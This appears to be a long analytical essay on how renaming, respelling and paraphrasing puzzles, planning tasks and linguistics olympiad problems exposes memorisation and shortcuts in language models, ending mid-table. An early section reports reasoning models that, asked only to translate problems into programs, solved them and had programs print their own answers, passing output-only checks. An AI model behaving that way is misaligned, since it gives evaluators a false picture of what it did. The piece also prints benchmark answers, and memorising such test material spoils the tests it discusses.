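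Short answers may have lowered the translation scores in LogicSkills. GPT-4o scored 73% there without being allowed to explain, while GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, translated 84% of the course exercises correctly when its prompt encouraged step-by-step reasoning. This is only a hint, because the sentences are different. More thinking doesn't always help, since the two Qwen models in the extended version of *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) translated equally well with thinking on and off.

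### Solving while translating

Thinking also makes it harder to separate translation from inference. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models to turn scheduling problems, logic puzzles and planning problems into programs, and to leave the solving to the programs. They examined what the models wrote before each program in 2,000 cases. The model had started to solve the problem itself in 85% of them, and had reached a complete answer in 77%.

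Most of the programs didn't use that answer and computed their own. But 9% reused at least part of it, and 47 programs just printed it. A test of the output alone can't detect this when the answer is right. All 26 correct printed answers passed, although they provided no evidence about translation. When the model's own answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it was correct, compared with 32% of those that computed the answer independently.

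Telling the models not to solve the problem reduced this behaviour by only about a quarter. Amonkar and colleagues reduced it by 97%, without lowering accuracy, by replacing the values in the problem, such as meeting times, with placeholders and supplying the real values only when the program ran. This method needs a problem with values that can be held back, and a syllogism has none. The translation tasks in LogicSkills and in Brunello and colleagues' study avoid the behaviour more simply by giving the model one sentence at a time, which leaves it nothing to solve.

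## Known puzzles with their words replaced (Mystery-Zebra)

In a grid puzzle, the solver uses clues to work out who lives where and what each person drinks or owns. In this small one, a Greek, a Dane and a Pole live in three houses in a row, and each drinks tea, coffee or milk:

- The Greek lives in the middle house.
- The tea drinker lives immediately to the left of the Greek.
- The Dane drinks coffee.

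The tea drinker lives in the first house. The Dane drinks coffee and so must live in the third, which means the Pole drinks tea and the Greek drinks milk.

The Zebra puzzle has five houses and five categories: colour, nationality, drink, cigarettes and pet. According to *MultiZebraLogic* (2025), such puzzles first appeared in print in 1962. puzzles.wiki's *Zebra Puzzle* notes that the questions are who drinks water and who owns the zebra, although no clue mentions either. The answers (the Norwegian and the Japanese) are widely available online, so a language model can give them without solving the puzzle. A no-passage test can't detect this, just as it can't detect memorised exam questions.

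Less famous puzzles can also end up in training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5% of the test puzzles from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of grid puzzles, word for word in the data used to train Olmo 3. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed this. The researchers then trained Olmo 3 further on half of the puzzles. Its accuracy rose from 36.9% to 48.4% on that half and to 43.4% on the other. Training on reworded versions of the same puzzles barely helped and sometimes lowered the scores. The benefit seems to depend heavily on the exact wording, so replacing the words of a known puzzle should make memory much less useful.

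### Invented animals and disguised blocks

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) applied this idea to chains of simple deductions. Its dataset, PrOntoQA, has three kinds of categories. The last two examples come from *How to think step-by-step* (2024).

- True: cats are carnivores, carnivores are not herbivorous, and Fae is a cat, so Fae is not herbivorous.
- False: vertebrates are carnivores, carnivores are spicy, and Rex is a vertebrate, so Rex is spicy.
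- Fictional: a lempus is a tumpus, a tumpus is bright, and Max is a lempus, so Max is bright.

GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT usually made valid individual steps, even with fictional and false categories. But when several valid steps were possible, they sometimes chose one that led away from the conclusion. They did this much less often with true categories, so knowledge of real animals probably helped them choose the right step. The small models in Valentino and colleagues' steering experiments still did little better than guessing on PrOntoQA in 2025. No one seems to have published a comparison of the three kinds of categories on reasoning models.

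Blocksworld is a planning task in which the solver moves blocks one at a time to build given stacks. *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark of planning tasks, includes a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but renames the actions. Picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down "succumb", stacking it "overcome" and unstacking it "feast". *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) calls this disguise "deceptive" because the new words have misleading meanings, and also tests random strings in their place.

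*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested the models of the time on 600 small tasks. The best conventional model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% in plain Blocksworld, but no conventional model reached 5% when the words were replaced. GPT-4 reached only 10% when the prompt explained how to translate the words back, compared with about 35% in plain Blocksworld, so not knowing what the words meant can't have been its only problem. It may have struggled to keep track of the translation.

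OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain tasks, 52.8% with misleading words and 37.3% with random strings. Valmeekam and colleagues added the random strings in case the misleading words, which were already published, were in o1's training data. They changed the prompt format at the same time, so we can't tell which change lowered the score. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports a similar drop in a second planning domain, from 94% to 52%.

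Newer models lose much less accuracy when random strings replace the names in a task. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. The table shows how many tasks each model solved with ordinary names and with random strings.

| Model | All 360 tasks, ordinary | All 360 tasks, random | 45 Blocksworld tasks, ordinary | 45 Blocksworld tasks, random |
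|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |

Random strings don't always hide what a task is. In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognised four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure. But recognition can't explain much of its success, because with random names it solved seven fewer tasks both in those four domains (from 104 to 97) and in the four it never recognised (from 141 to 134). It also needed more reasoning with random names.

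### Two famous puzzles in new words

Beyer and Reed (2025) adapted word replacement to grid puzzles in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*. Their benchmark, Mystery-Zebra, has 4,290 puzzles. Forty are versions of the Zebra puzzle and the similar Einstein puzzle, whose answer is that the German owns the fish. The other 4,250 are new.

Beyer and Reed first rephrased the clues of the famous puzzles in a uniform style. They then replaced between one and five of the categories, or kept the categories and replaced every item in them. This is how one Zebra clue changes, using their word lists and sentence patterns:

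| Version | Clue |
|---|---|
| Original | Coffee is drunk in the green house. |
| Rephrased | The person drinking coffee is the person who likes green. |
| Same categories, new items | The person drinking cola is the person who likes black. |
| All five categories replaced | The person playing go is the person eating zucchini. |

The models had to fill in the whole grid, and their score was the share of correct cells. Random guessing gets 20%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were nearly perfect on the original Einstein puzzle, but their scores fell close to the guessing level as Beyer and Reed replaced more categories. DeepSeek-R1 did well with up to two categories replaced and then declined. Most of the smallest models scored close to the guessing level on almost every version.

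Scores on the Zebra puzzle were lower overall, although GPT-4o-mini got 97% on the rephrased version. When more than two categories were replaced, only R1 did clearly better than guessing, and it didn't do so consistently.

R1's errors are good evidence of recall. In partly replaced puzzles, it filled in the unchanged rows perfectly and made its mistakes in the replaced ones. The clues link the rows, so a model that worked everything out from the clues would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

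In a second test, Beyer and Reed asked for the position of one item at a time. The table shows averages over the 25 items in each puzzle, calculated from their per-item results. Random guessing would again score 20%.

| Version | GPT-4o, Einstein | GPT-4o, Zebra | GPT-4o-mini, Einstein | GPT-4o-mini, Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 77% | 84% | 63% |
| Rephrased | 85% | 47% | 77% | 61% |
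| Same categories, new items | 24% | 32% | 36% | 33% |
| All five categories replaced | 36% | 41% | 35% | 43% |

Putting new items in the old categories lowered the scores about as much as using five new categories. Unfamiliar words are an unlikely explanation, since cola and black are no harder to understand than coffee and green. Even in the replaced versions, the models almost always correctly placed the two items whose positions the clues state directly, so they could read at least the simplest clues.

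Some of the replacements are flawed. The new items for the Zebra puzzle include German, cat, bird and Pall Mall, which all appear in the Einstein puzzle, so a model's memory of one puzzle could interfere with solving the other. In one version of the Einstein puzzle, replacing "blue" with "motorbike" also changed the cigar brand Bluemaster to "motorbikemaster".

### Clues that allow a second solution

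A more serious problem is that the rephrasing changed what some clues say. In the original Zebra puzzle, the green house is "immediately to the right of" the ivory house. The rephrased clue leaves out "immediately" and only places green "to the right of" ivory. If this can mean anywhere to the right, the following grid also satisfies every clue:

| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 | House 4 | House 5 |
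|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | ivory | blue | red | green | yellow |
| Nationality | Norwegian | Ukrainian | English | Japanese | Spanish |
| Drink | orange juice | tea | milk | coffee | water |
| Cigarettes | Lucky Strike | Chesterfields | Old Gold | Parliaments | Kools |
| Pet | fox | zebra | snails | horse | dog |

Here the Ukrainian owns the zebra. A model that gave this answer would match the key in only 11 of the 25 cells.

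The Einstein puzzle has the same ambiguity even in the original, where the green house is "on the left of" the white one. In one of the other solutions this allows, the Dane owns the fish and only three cells match the key, fewer than the five expected from guessing. Beyer and Reed treat the looser reading as a misinterpretation and report that the GPT models were prone to it.

A model that has memorized the published answer doesn't need to resolve the ambiguity. Once the words are replaced, it has to guess what the clue means, so part of the drop may come from interpretations that don't match the answer key. We don't know how large that part is, but repeating the test with "immediately" added to the clues would show it.

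### Unfamiliar words or large puzzles

The 4,250 new puzzles come in 42 sizes, with one to seven categories and two to seven items in each. They also have 12 levels of difficulty, based on how much the clues reveal. A level 1 clue might say that the coffee drinker likes green. A level 12 clue might say that the coffee drinker doesn't like green or doesn't own a dog, or both.

Puzzle size affected accuracy more than the type of clue did. On puzzles with five categories, Llama 3.3-70B, the best of the six open models tested, filled in 89% of cells correctly for two houses, 54% for three and 34% for five. Guessing would get 50%, 33% and 20%. The model's average fell from 57% at level 1 to 31% at level 12, but part of that drop comes from size, because the hardest levels have no two-house puzzles.

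The new puzzles use ordinary words, and their answers were not on the Internet. Llama 3.3-70B still scored only 34% on puzzles the size of the Zebra puzzle. Beyer and Reed found that the open models did about as badly on the famous puzzles in new words, which suggests that the original wording had mainly helped these models remember the answer. The test can't show whether the new words made the reasoning harder, because the models could hardly solve puzzles of this size in any words. Replacing the words in new three-house puzzles would be a better test, but Mystery-Zebra replaces words only in the famous puzzles. Beyer and Reed also didn't test GPT-4o or R1 on the new puzzles.

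There seem to be no published results on Mystery-Zebra from the strongest models of 2026, but there are newer results on similar puzzles. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026), Qwen3-4B on its own solved 98% of small zebra puzzles, 71% of medium ones, 6.5% of large ones and none of the largest. When it only translated the clues and passed them to a solver, the best figures were 97%, 97%, 83% and 52%. Large puzzles are therefore hard for this model mostly because of the solving, though translation errors also become more likely. Ordinary words caused some of these errors. In one puzzle, the model confused the categories "animal" and "pet", and the solver found no solution.

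### What a drop can come from

A model may score lower on a puzzle with new words because it can no longer recall a memorized answer, mixes up the new names, or follows their everyday meanings. Replacing the words in a puzzle that has never been public rules out the first cause. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) did this with 40 newly generated Blocksworld tasks in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*. Qwen 2.5-72B solved 67.5% of the tasks with the ordinary names, 47.5% with half the names replaced by meaningless strings, and 40% with all of them replaced.

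Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how easily the model could interpret the vocabulary. The additional errors were malformed actions and actions the rules didn't allow at that point. A model could make such errors because it no longer knew what "stack" meant, or because it confused one string with another. New names don't always lower scores. The models in LogicSkills scored about the same in English and in nonce words.

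Several kinds of replacement are needed to tell whether a model confuses the new names with one another or is misled by their meanings. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave models the formal rules of 35 games and asked for the exact state after five moves. They kept the original names or replaced them with random strings, numbered placeholders ("term1", "term2") or unrelated dictionary words such as "chair" and "forest". The table shows the percentage of states the models got entirely right.

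| Model | Original names | Random strings | Numbered placeholders | Dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4 | 64.3 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Every model scored lowest with dictionary words. These are at least as easy to tell apart as random strings, so the lower scores probably come from the words' meanings. Świechowski and colleagues also suggest that models confuse placeholders because they look so similar. The evidence for this is weaker, because two of the four models did slightly better with placeholders than with random strings. But placeholders lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8.9 percentage points with one move and by 18.1 with ten, as one would expect if every move gave it another chance to mix up the names.

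The difference in results between original names and random strings is harder to interpret. Many of the games are well known, so a model may have learned how chess pieces move during training. Alternatively, a name such as "capture" may help it follow the rules. Testing invented games with meaningful names would distinguish these explanations.

Familiar subject matter can also cause errors. The description of a game called *farmers* leaves out two rules that a reader would assume from common sense, about what happens to a player's other goods after the player buys or grows something. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro about mistakes in the description, it identified the omission. But during the test, the Gemini models answered as if the missing rules were there, so their answers were wrong under the rules in the prompt.

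## Language puzzles in altered spelling (LingOly-TOO)

A zebra puzzle can survive having its words replaced because each word is only a label. In a linguistics olympiad problem, the solver has to look inside the words. These lines come from a problem about Beja, a language of north-eastern Sudan, which Inspect Evals' *LingOly*, a guide to running two benchmarks of such problems, prints in full:

- *uutak tim'ari tamya*: The man ate the food.
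- *uuyaas ookaam danbiil*: The dog is collecting the camel.
- *ootak kanriifu*: He can meet the man.
- *oofaar rhita*: She saw the flower.
- *hataay tamaabu*: He has eaten a horse.

One of the tasks is to translate *uukaam ootak rhaabu*. "The man" is *uutak* when he does something and *ootak* when someone does something to him, so *uu-* marks the subject and *oo-* the object. *Kaam* is "camel", *rh-* is "see", and the ending *-aabu* means that someone has done something. The sentence therefore means "The camel has seen the man".

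Anyone who speaks Beja can read the sentence without solving the puzzle. Olympiads mostly choose rare languages for this reason, but a language that is rare among British teenagers may be common in a model's training data. According to *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025), the benchmark LingOly has 1,133 questions from 90 problems of the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Some of the problems are about Japanese, Finnish or Italian. In *UNVEILING*, Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025) ran a no-passage test on 45 of LingOly's translation puzzles and discarded 22 because a model could answer them without seeing the examples. When Inspect Evals ran LingOly in June 2025, GPT-4o scored 41.7% with the examples and 13.6% without them.

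### Changing the letters and keeping the rules

In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) respelled the unfamiliar language in 82 of these problems. They kept all the examples, unlike Majmudar and Filatova, who use their Question Damage Score to choose examples to delete. They also replaced the language's name with "Language X" and removed details about where people speak it, unless a solver might need them.

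The letters can't be shuffled at random. In Turkish, the ending that means "without" has four forms, and the last vowel of the word determines which one to use:

| Ending | Vowels it follows |
|---|---|
| -sız | a, ı |
| -siz | e, i |
| -suz | o, u |
| -süz | ö, ü |

The two vowels in each row sound similar because speakers make both with their lips in the same shape and their tongue towards the same end of the mouth. A solver who notices this needs only one rule, that the ending has to match the vowel before it. If someone swapped ü and ı and left the other vowels alone, words with ö would take -sız and words with a would take -süz. The endings would no longer match, and the solver would have to work out arbitrary pairings from about a dozen words. Khouja and colleagues therefore only replace one whole pair with another, so e and i might become a and ı.

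LingOly-TOO has a separate set of respelling rules for each problem. In a Somali problem, *t* turns into *d* after four consonants made in the throat, so those four can be exchanged only with one another, and *t* and *d* stay as they are. Some whole words also have to keep their spelling. In a problem about Taa, many contestants got started by guessing that *bòkòsè* was borrowed from a word for "box", and respelling it would have removed that clue.

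Inspect Evals shows one of the respelled Turkish sheets, which includes *semepib* ("cashless"), *pölpüb* ("endless") and *pıspıb* ("lacking milk"). The solver has to find the two words on the sheet that break the rules because they are loanwords. They are *ıçzenpıb* ("unsuccessful") and *seçespıb* ("lacking strength"). In both, the last vowel before the ending is *e*, so they should end in *-pib*, as *semepib* does.

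However, this sheet wrongly gives two different Turkish endings the same spelling. The Turkish for "lacking milk" is *sütsüz* and for "nameless" is *isimsiz*, but the sheet has *pıspıb* and *ıpırpıb*, which both end in *-pıb*. The sheet merges two of the four vowel pairs into one, so the solver has three forms to find instead of four. This makes it slightly easier than the original. The pronunciation notes still explain how to say *o* and *u*, which appear in none of the words. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample of the respelled problems and found that all of them could be solved by the same steps. One faulty sheet doesn't contradict that, but it shows that the rules didn't always work as described.

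### Three scores

Each problem has several questions, most of them with several parts, and the original problems have 1,005 parts in total. Khouja and colleagues made up to six respelled versions of each problem, which brings the total to 6,995 parts. An answer has to match the key exactly. When asked for "your iguana" in Ulwa, with "your" in the plural, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote *kahmana* instead of *kahmanama* and received no credit. Khouja and colleagues defend exact matching by pointing out that *kahma* ("iguana") is in the problem, so a model could get partial credit just by copying it.

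For each question, let s₀ be the share of parts a model gets right in the original spelling, and s₁ to s₆ the shares in the six respelled versions. The three scores start from different values for the question:

- original score: s₀
- obfuscated score: (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₆) / 6
- worst-version score: the lowest share in any version

LingOly-TOO then averages each score over the questions in a problem, and then over the 82 problems. If a model gets 3, 4, 2, 3, 4 and 3 parts right on the six versions of a four-part question, its obfuscated score for that question is 19/24, or 79%, and its worst-version score is 50%.

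The best models scored about 59% on the original problems. GPT-5 had the highest score on the respelled versions, 48%, and got 29% on the worst-version measure. It scored 81% on the respelled versions of the easiest problems and 31% on those of the hardest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better when it reasoned before answering, scoring 44% with thinking and 30% without. The prompt asked for only the answers, so without thinking the model had to translate immediately.

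Khouja and colleagues see the worst-version score as evidence that the models' reasoning is brittle. Brittleness may explain part of the low score, but the lowest of several results is below the average even when the versions are equally hard. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting a one-part question right, whatever the spelling. Its worst-version score would be only 26% (0.8⁶), because it has to get all six versions right. Running one version six times and taking the lowest result would show how much of GPT-5's fall from 48% to 29% is due to ordinary variation between runs.

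The difference between the first two scores is more stable. On the public leaderboard, GPT-4o has 31.4% on the originals and 15.6% on the respelled versions. Inspect Evals got 35.8% and 19.6% in its own run, so both scores were about four points higher but the difference hardly changed.

### Which languages lost most

Scores fell most in languages the models must have known well. Averaged over the respelled versions, the drop was 59 percentage points for the Japanese and Finnish problems and 57 for the Italian one. Khouja and colleagues used a language's number of speakers as a rough measure of how much text in it the models had seen. At the two hardest levels, scores tended to drop more for languages with more speakers, in both reasoning models and others.

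This is the best evidence in the paper that knowledge of the languages raises the original scores. Strange spelling alone probably wouldn't hurt so much more in Japanese than in a language with a few thousand speakers. But part of the difference may arise because low scores have less room to fall. A model that gets 5% on a hard problem in a rare language can lose at most five points. The number of speakers is also a poor guide to the amount of text. Somali has about 24 million speakers, several times as many as Finnish, but there is probably much more Finnish text on the web.

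In a few problems, such as those on Navajo and Tadaksahak, some of the respelled versions raised scores.

### Four checks on the explanation

Khouja and colleagues tried to confirm that lost knowledge causes the drop. They first removed the examples so that nobody could solve the problems by reasoning. The last two columns leave out answers that are easy to guess, such as digits, single letters, "yes" and "no".

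| Model | Original | Respelled | Original, hard to guess | Respelled, hard to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 2% | 7% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

Some of GPT-4o's correct answers were plain translations, such as *Aeth meddyg i Gymru* for "A doctor went to Wales". The respelling clearly stopped this. But knowledge that works without the examples added only about six points to GPT-4o's score, and its gap on the leaderboard is almost 16 points. Knowledge may help more when combined with the examples, for instance when an example confirms a model's uncertain recall of a Welsh verb. The test can't show whether that accounts for the other ten points.

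Tokenization is another possible cause, since respelled words may be split into less useful pieces. To test this, Khouja and colleagues gave the multilingual model Aya-23-35B the same problems with dashes between the letters, and then with each letter as a separate token.

| Version of the text | Original | Respelled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal tokens | 8.7% | 5.0% | 3.7 |
| Dashes between letters | 5.1% | 4.5% | 0.6 |
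| One token per letter | 5.3% | 3.5% | 1.8 |

They conclude that tokens alone don't explain the drop, because neither change improved the scores and the respelled problems remained harder each time. But the gap between the original and respelled problems shrank by half with single letters and almost disappeared with dashes. This could be because the originals had been benefiting from convenient tokens, or because the dashes stopped the model from recognising Finnish words, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Aya's scores are also so low that differences of a point or two mean little.

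Choudhary and colleagues found other evidence that the way words are divided matters. In puzzles with complicated word structure, they marked the boundaries between the meaningful parts of words, as in *help-less-ness*, and the better models' scores went up. Single letters are not meaningful parts, so the experiment with Aya didn't test this kind of division.

The third check deals with memorised answers. Khouja and colleagues obtained five hard problems from the 2025 olympiad before anyone put them online.

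| Model | Original | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 25% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 9% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 10% | 8% |

The models can't have memorised these problems, yet their scores still fell by six points on average. Five problems is a small sample, but the result makes it unlikely that memorised answers explain the whole gap. It doesn't show whether the drop came from the models' knowledge of the languages or only from difficulty processing the new spelling.

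Finally, they wrote out solution steps for two problems and gave four models these steps along with the respelled versions. The average score rose from 66% to 76%. One might expect a larger improvement if the models had failed only because they couldn't find the rules, so they apparently also made mistakes applying rules they were given. Both problems had unusually short solutions, and the models already scored far higher on them than on the whole benchmark, so the hints might affect a typical problem differently.

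### A trial with people

Khouja and colleagues also ran a randomised trial to measure how much harder the respelling makes a problem for someone who never knew the language, which these checks don't show. The participants were 172 university graduates who spoke only English. Each received one of six easy problems, either in the original spelling or respelled, and had up to 45 minutes to solve it, with a bonus for a good score. The table compares their average scores with those the paper's appendix gives for the models. The last column shows the score that random answers in the right format would get.

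| Language | People, original | People, respelled | Models, original | Models, respelled | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warlpiri | 39.9% | 44.6% | 46.7% | 27.7% | 20.8% |
| Umbrian | 18.7% | 11.5% | 30.0% | 18.7% | 0% |
| Kabyle | 27.7% | 12.0% | 24.0% | 19.6% | 5.0% |
| Tariana | 7.1% | 0% | 14.1% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Ligurian | 22.9% | 24.8% | 44.8% | 16.9% | 28.6% |
| Amele | 15.0% | 3.3% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 0% |
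| All | 21.7% | 16.0% | 27.8% | 15.0% | 9.2% |

People scored 5.7 percentage points lower on the respelled problems, or 5.8 after adjusting for how many people were given each problem. They didn't know these languages, so unless the difference is due to chance, something other than the loss of prior knowledge must have made the respelled versions harder.

Khouja and colleagues suggest two causes. The respelled words may look so odd that people give up sooner. People who were given them did spend somewhat less time on the problem. Alternatively, knowing English may have helped people solve the original versions. The Umbrian problem includes the Latin words *populum* and *urbs*, which resemble "population" and "urban", and the Ligurian one includes *pásta*.

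The paper's appendix and main text give different comparisons between models and people. In the appendix, the models lost 12.8 points on these six problems, more than twice as much as people. Khouja and colleagues say this supports their claim that models benefit from knowing the languages. In the main text, the models fell from 45% to 37%, which the paper gives as a drop of 8.6 points, and the reasoning models lost about as much as people did (5.8). The two results may be averages over different sets of models.

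If people's loss measures the effect of strange spelling alone, the main text's figures leave only about three points of the models' loss for knowledge to explain, and none of the reasoning models' loss. These problems therefore provide no evidence that reasoning models were bypassing reasoning. The abstract presents a drop from 59% to 48% as a sign that even the best models use shortcuts, but people, who had no shortcut to lose, dropped by about half as many points. The best models also lost a smaller share of their score than people did, about a fifth compared with about a quarter, although on different problems. GPT-4o lost half of its score over the whole benchmark, so the claim about shortcuts fits older models better.

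The trial doesn't settle the matter in the models' favour either. The estimated loss of 5.8 points is very uncertain, with a 95% margin that runs from a loss of about 12 points to no loss. Only half of the participants did better than guessing, and each figure for people in the table is based on 13 to 15 participants. An equal drop in people and models may also have different causes, since a word like *ıçzenpıb* might discourage a person but is unlikely to discourage a model.

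More importantly, Khouja and colleagues chose languages that Google Translate couldn't help with, to stop participants from cheating. Models know the least about those languages, so altering the spelling deprives them of less knowledge. The trial is therefore weak evidence about Japanese and Finnish, where the models' drops were ten times as large. It would be much better to test people who speak only English on the Japanese and Finnish problems. If their scores fell by six points where the models' scores fell by 59, that would be strong evidence that the models had relied on knowing the language.

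For Ligurian, the models scored 16.9% on the respelled versions, well below the 28.6% they could have got by guessing. Losing their knowledge of Ligurian, or of the related language Italian, should have lowered their score only to the guessing level, which suggests another cause. Perhaps the respelled words misled them, or they gave answers in the wrong format.

Khouja and colleagues accept that the drops should not be attributed to language exposure alone. Even a drop entirely due to lost knowledge wouldn't show that a model can't reason. A model that knows Japanese doesn't need to work out its grammar from a dozen examples, so its score on the original problem doesn't show whether it could. The respelled score measures that ability better, though it may be a few points too low.

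### Gold at the 2026 olympiad

The leaderboard is of little use for judging current models. By August 2025, Khouja's *lingoly-too* page on Hugging Face had gone five months without new scores, and the 2026 paper covers no model released after 2025. The closest evidence on later models comes from the International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL), whose problems are harder. In *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?*, yongzx reported that in 2025 the model, without internet access, answered only 8 of 98 questions from that year's contest and had "no chance" of a gold medal.

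A year later, a model reached that standard. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave models the five individual problems of the 2026 olympiad, which nobody outside the organisation had seen, and members of the official jury marked the answers and explanations of five systems. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 points, above the lowest gold-medal score of 70.0, and would have come fourth among 255 contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver.

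The models could not have memorised these problems, but they might have had some knowledge of the languages, which were Central Alaskan Yup'ik, Yélî Dnye, Iquito, Sakurabiat and Komnzo. Sánchez and colleagues tested for this with multiple-choice questions about the languages and their words. Kimi K2.6 averaged 83.2% on these questions and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 68.7%, but Claude scored 75.1 on the olympiad problems by automatic marking and Kimi scored 45.2. Across nine models, those with higher scores on the language questions tended to solve more of the problems, but the link was weak and might only mean that stronger models are better at both.

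They also removed the names of the languages and the background information from the problems. Claude's score fell from 60.1 to 57.2, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 39.4 to 46.8. (These scores are lower than the others because Sánchez and colleagues didn't clean up the format of the answers first.) No single model's score changed by more than chance could explain. Only the Yélî Dnye problem became clearly harder, with scores falling by 5.8 points on average. In that problem the language's name is a clue, because *dnye* means "language" and one item to translate is *nkéli dnye*, "English language". Removing the name took away part of the puzzle as well as a hint about the world, a mistake that the rules in LingOly-TOO are meant to prevent.

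This test hides much less than a respelling does, because the words stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out real words of these languages from four options 75% of the time, where guessing would get 25%. Still, very little text in any of the five languages is available online, so Claude probably didn't earn its points by reading them fluently. The parts of the problems that contestants found hard also tended to be hard for the models (a rank correlation of 0.57), as one would expect if both were working out the rules from the examples.

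Surface form can lower scores on such problems for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Sánchez and colleagues also ran an open contest for small models, in which most of the leading teams used the same 14-billion-parameter model as one of the organisers' own entries. The winners scored 19.8, more than double that entry's 9.4, without using a stronger model. Among other changes, the leading teams switched off a setting that discourages a model from repeating itself. The setting is meant to prevent rambling, but it also penalised correct answers because words in these languages often repeat the same letters.

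Scores also depend on how answers are marked. The jury gave the two strongest models about four points more than the automatic marking did, because the jury also gave credit for correct explanations. Garnham and Shareghi suggest in *Could language models win the International Linguistics Olympiad?* that existing benchmarks of language puzzles may understate how well models reason. This could well be true of LingOly-TOO, which gives no credit for an answer that follows the correct rule but has a mistake in the last syllable.

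The explanations also revealed errors that the answers alone would not have. In the Yélî Dnye problem, Gemini 3.6 Flash explained its first answers with the wrong theory that object names come from doubling colour words. When asked directly in a later question how colour words are formed, it gave the correct rule, that some of them come from doubling object names. It had been able to find the rule, but it treated each question separately and didn't go back to check its earlier answers.

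## The same logic in other sentences and languages (LogiQAte and ChLogic)

Renaming and respelling change the words a model has to work with. A paraphrase keeps both the subject and the logic and changes only the sentence. In textbook logic, these four sentences about a shop mean the same:

- If the shop is open, the light is on.
- The shop is open only if the light is on.
- The shop isn't open unless the light is on.
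- Either the shop is closed or the light is on.

Each sentence rules out exactly one situation, an open shop with the light off. A model that reliably draws the right conclusion from the first sentence but not from the third can evidently apply the rule but has trouble extracting it from the third sentence. Paraphrase is therefore a fairly direct test of reading, as long as the sentences are equivalent and none takes much more work to unpack.

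### Rewriting four kinds of problem

Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, present LogiQAte, a benchmark of 1,108 questions in four tasks. They rewrote each problem to make it harder to recognise without changing its answer.

- Logic (272 questions): decide whether a conclusion follows from some premises. The rewrites bury the premises in double negations and other equivalent forms.
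- Family relations (300): work out how two people are related. "Father" may become "grandfather's only son" at level 1 and "great-grandfather's only grandson" at level 2.
- Number series (284): find the missing number. Planet names or long computer codes replace some of the digits.
- Directions (252): work out where a walker ends up. The rewrites add detours that cancel out.

The logic problems come from FOLIO, the dataset used to test solver pipelines. GPT-4o simplified them and then applied at least four logical transformations to every premise, but left the conclusion unchanged. Prover9 checked that the new formulas were equivalent to the old ones, and two computer science students checked the English.

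The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained no worked examples, first for the original problems and then for the rewritten ones.

| Model | Logic | Family (original, level 1, level 2) | Number series | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98, 56 | 52, 46, 45 | 77, 60 | 64, 44 |
| o4-mini | 92, 68 | 69, 59, 41 | 60, 57 | 62, 45 |
| QwQ-32B | 77, 61 | 42, 26, 19 | 55, 53 | 59, 37 |
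| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78, 68 | 51, 35, 19 | 15, 2 | 52, 41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82, 69 | 49, 26, 21 | 28, 6 | 29, 17 |
| GPT-4o | 86, 74 | 57, 37, 27 | 24, 4 | 29, 14 |

Borah and colleagues conclude that current models parse questions "without deep understanding". But some scores on the original questions are suspiciously low. Answers had to match the key exactly, apart from capitals, spacing and punctuation. GPT-5's score on the original family puzzles rose from 52% to 73% when the prompt included worked examples, so many of its earlier errors may have been in the format of its answers.

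### Rewrites that changed the question

GPT-5 had the highest score on the original logic problems and the lowest on the rewritten ones. Some of the rewrites may have changed the meaning, in which case a model that interpreted them accurately would differ from the answer key more often. The result would be strange if the rewrites tested only reading.

The paper prints four rewritten problems that GPT-5 supposedly got wrong. In three of them, the rewrite is no longer equivalent to the original.

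| Original | Rewritten version | Answer key | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
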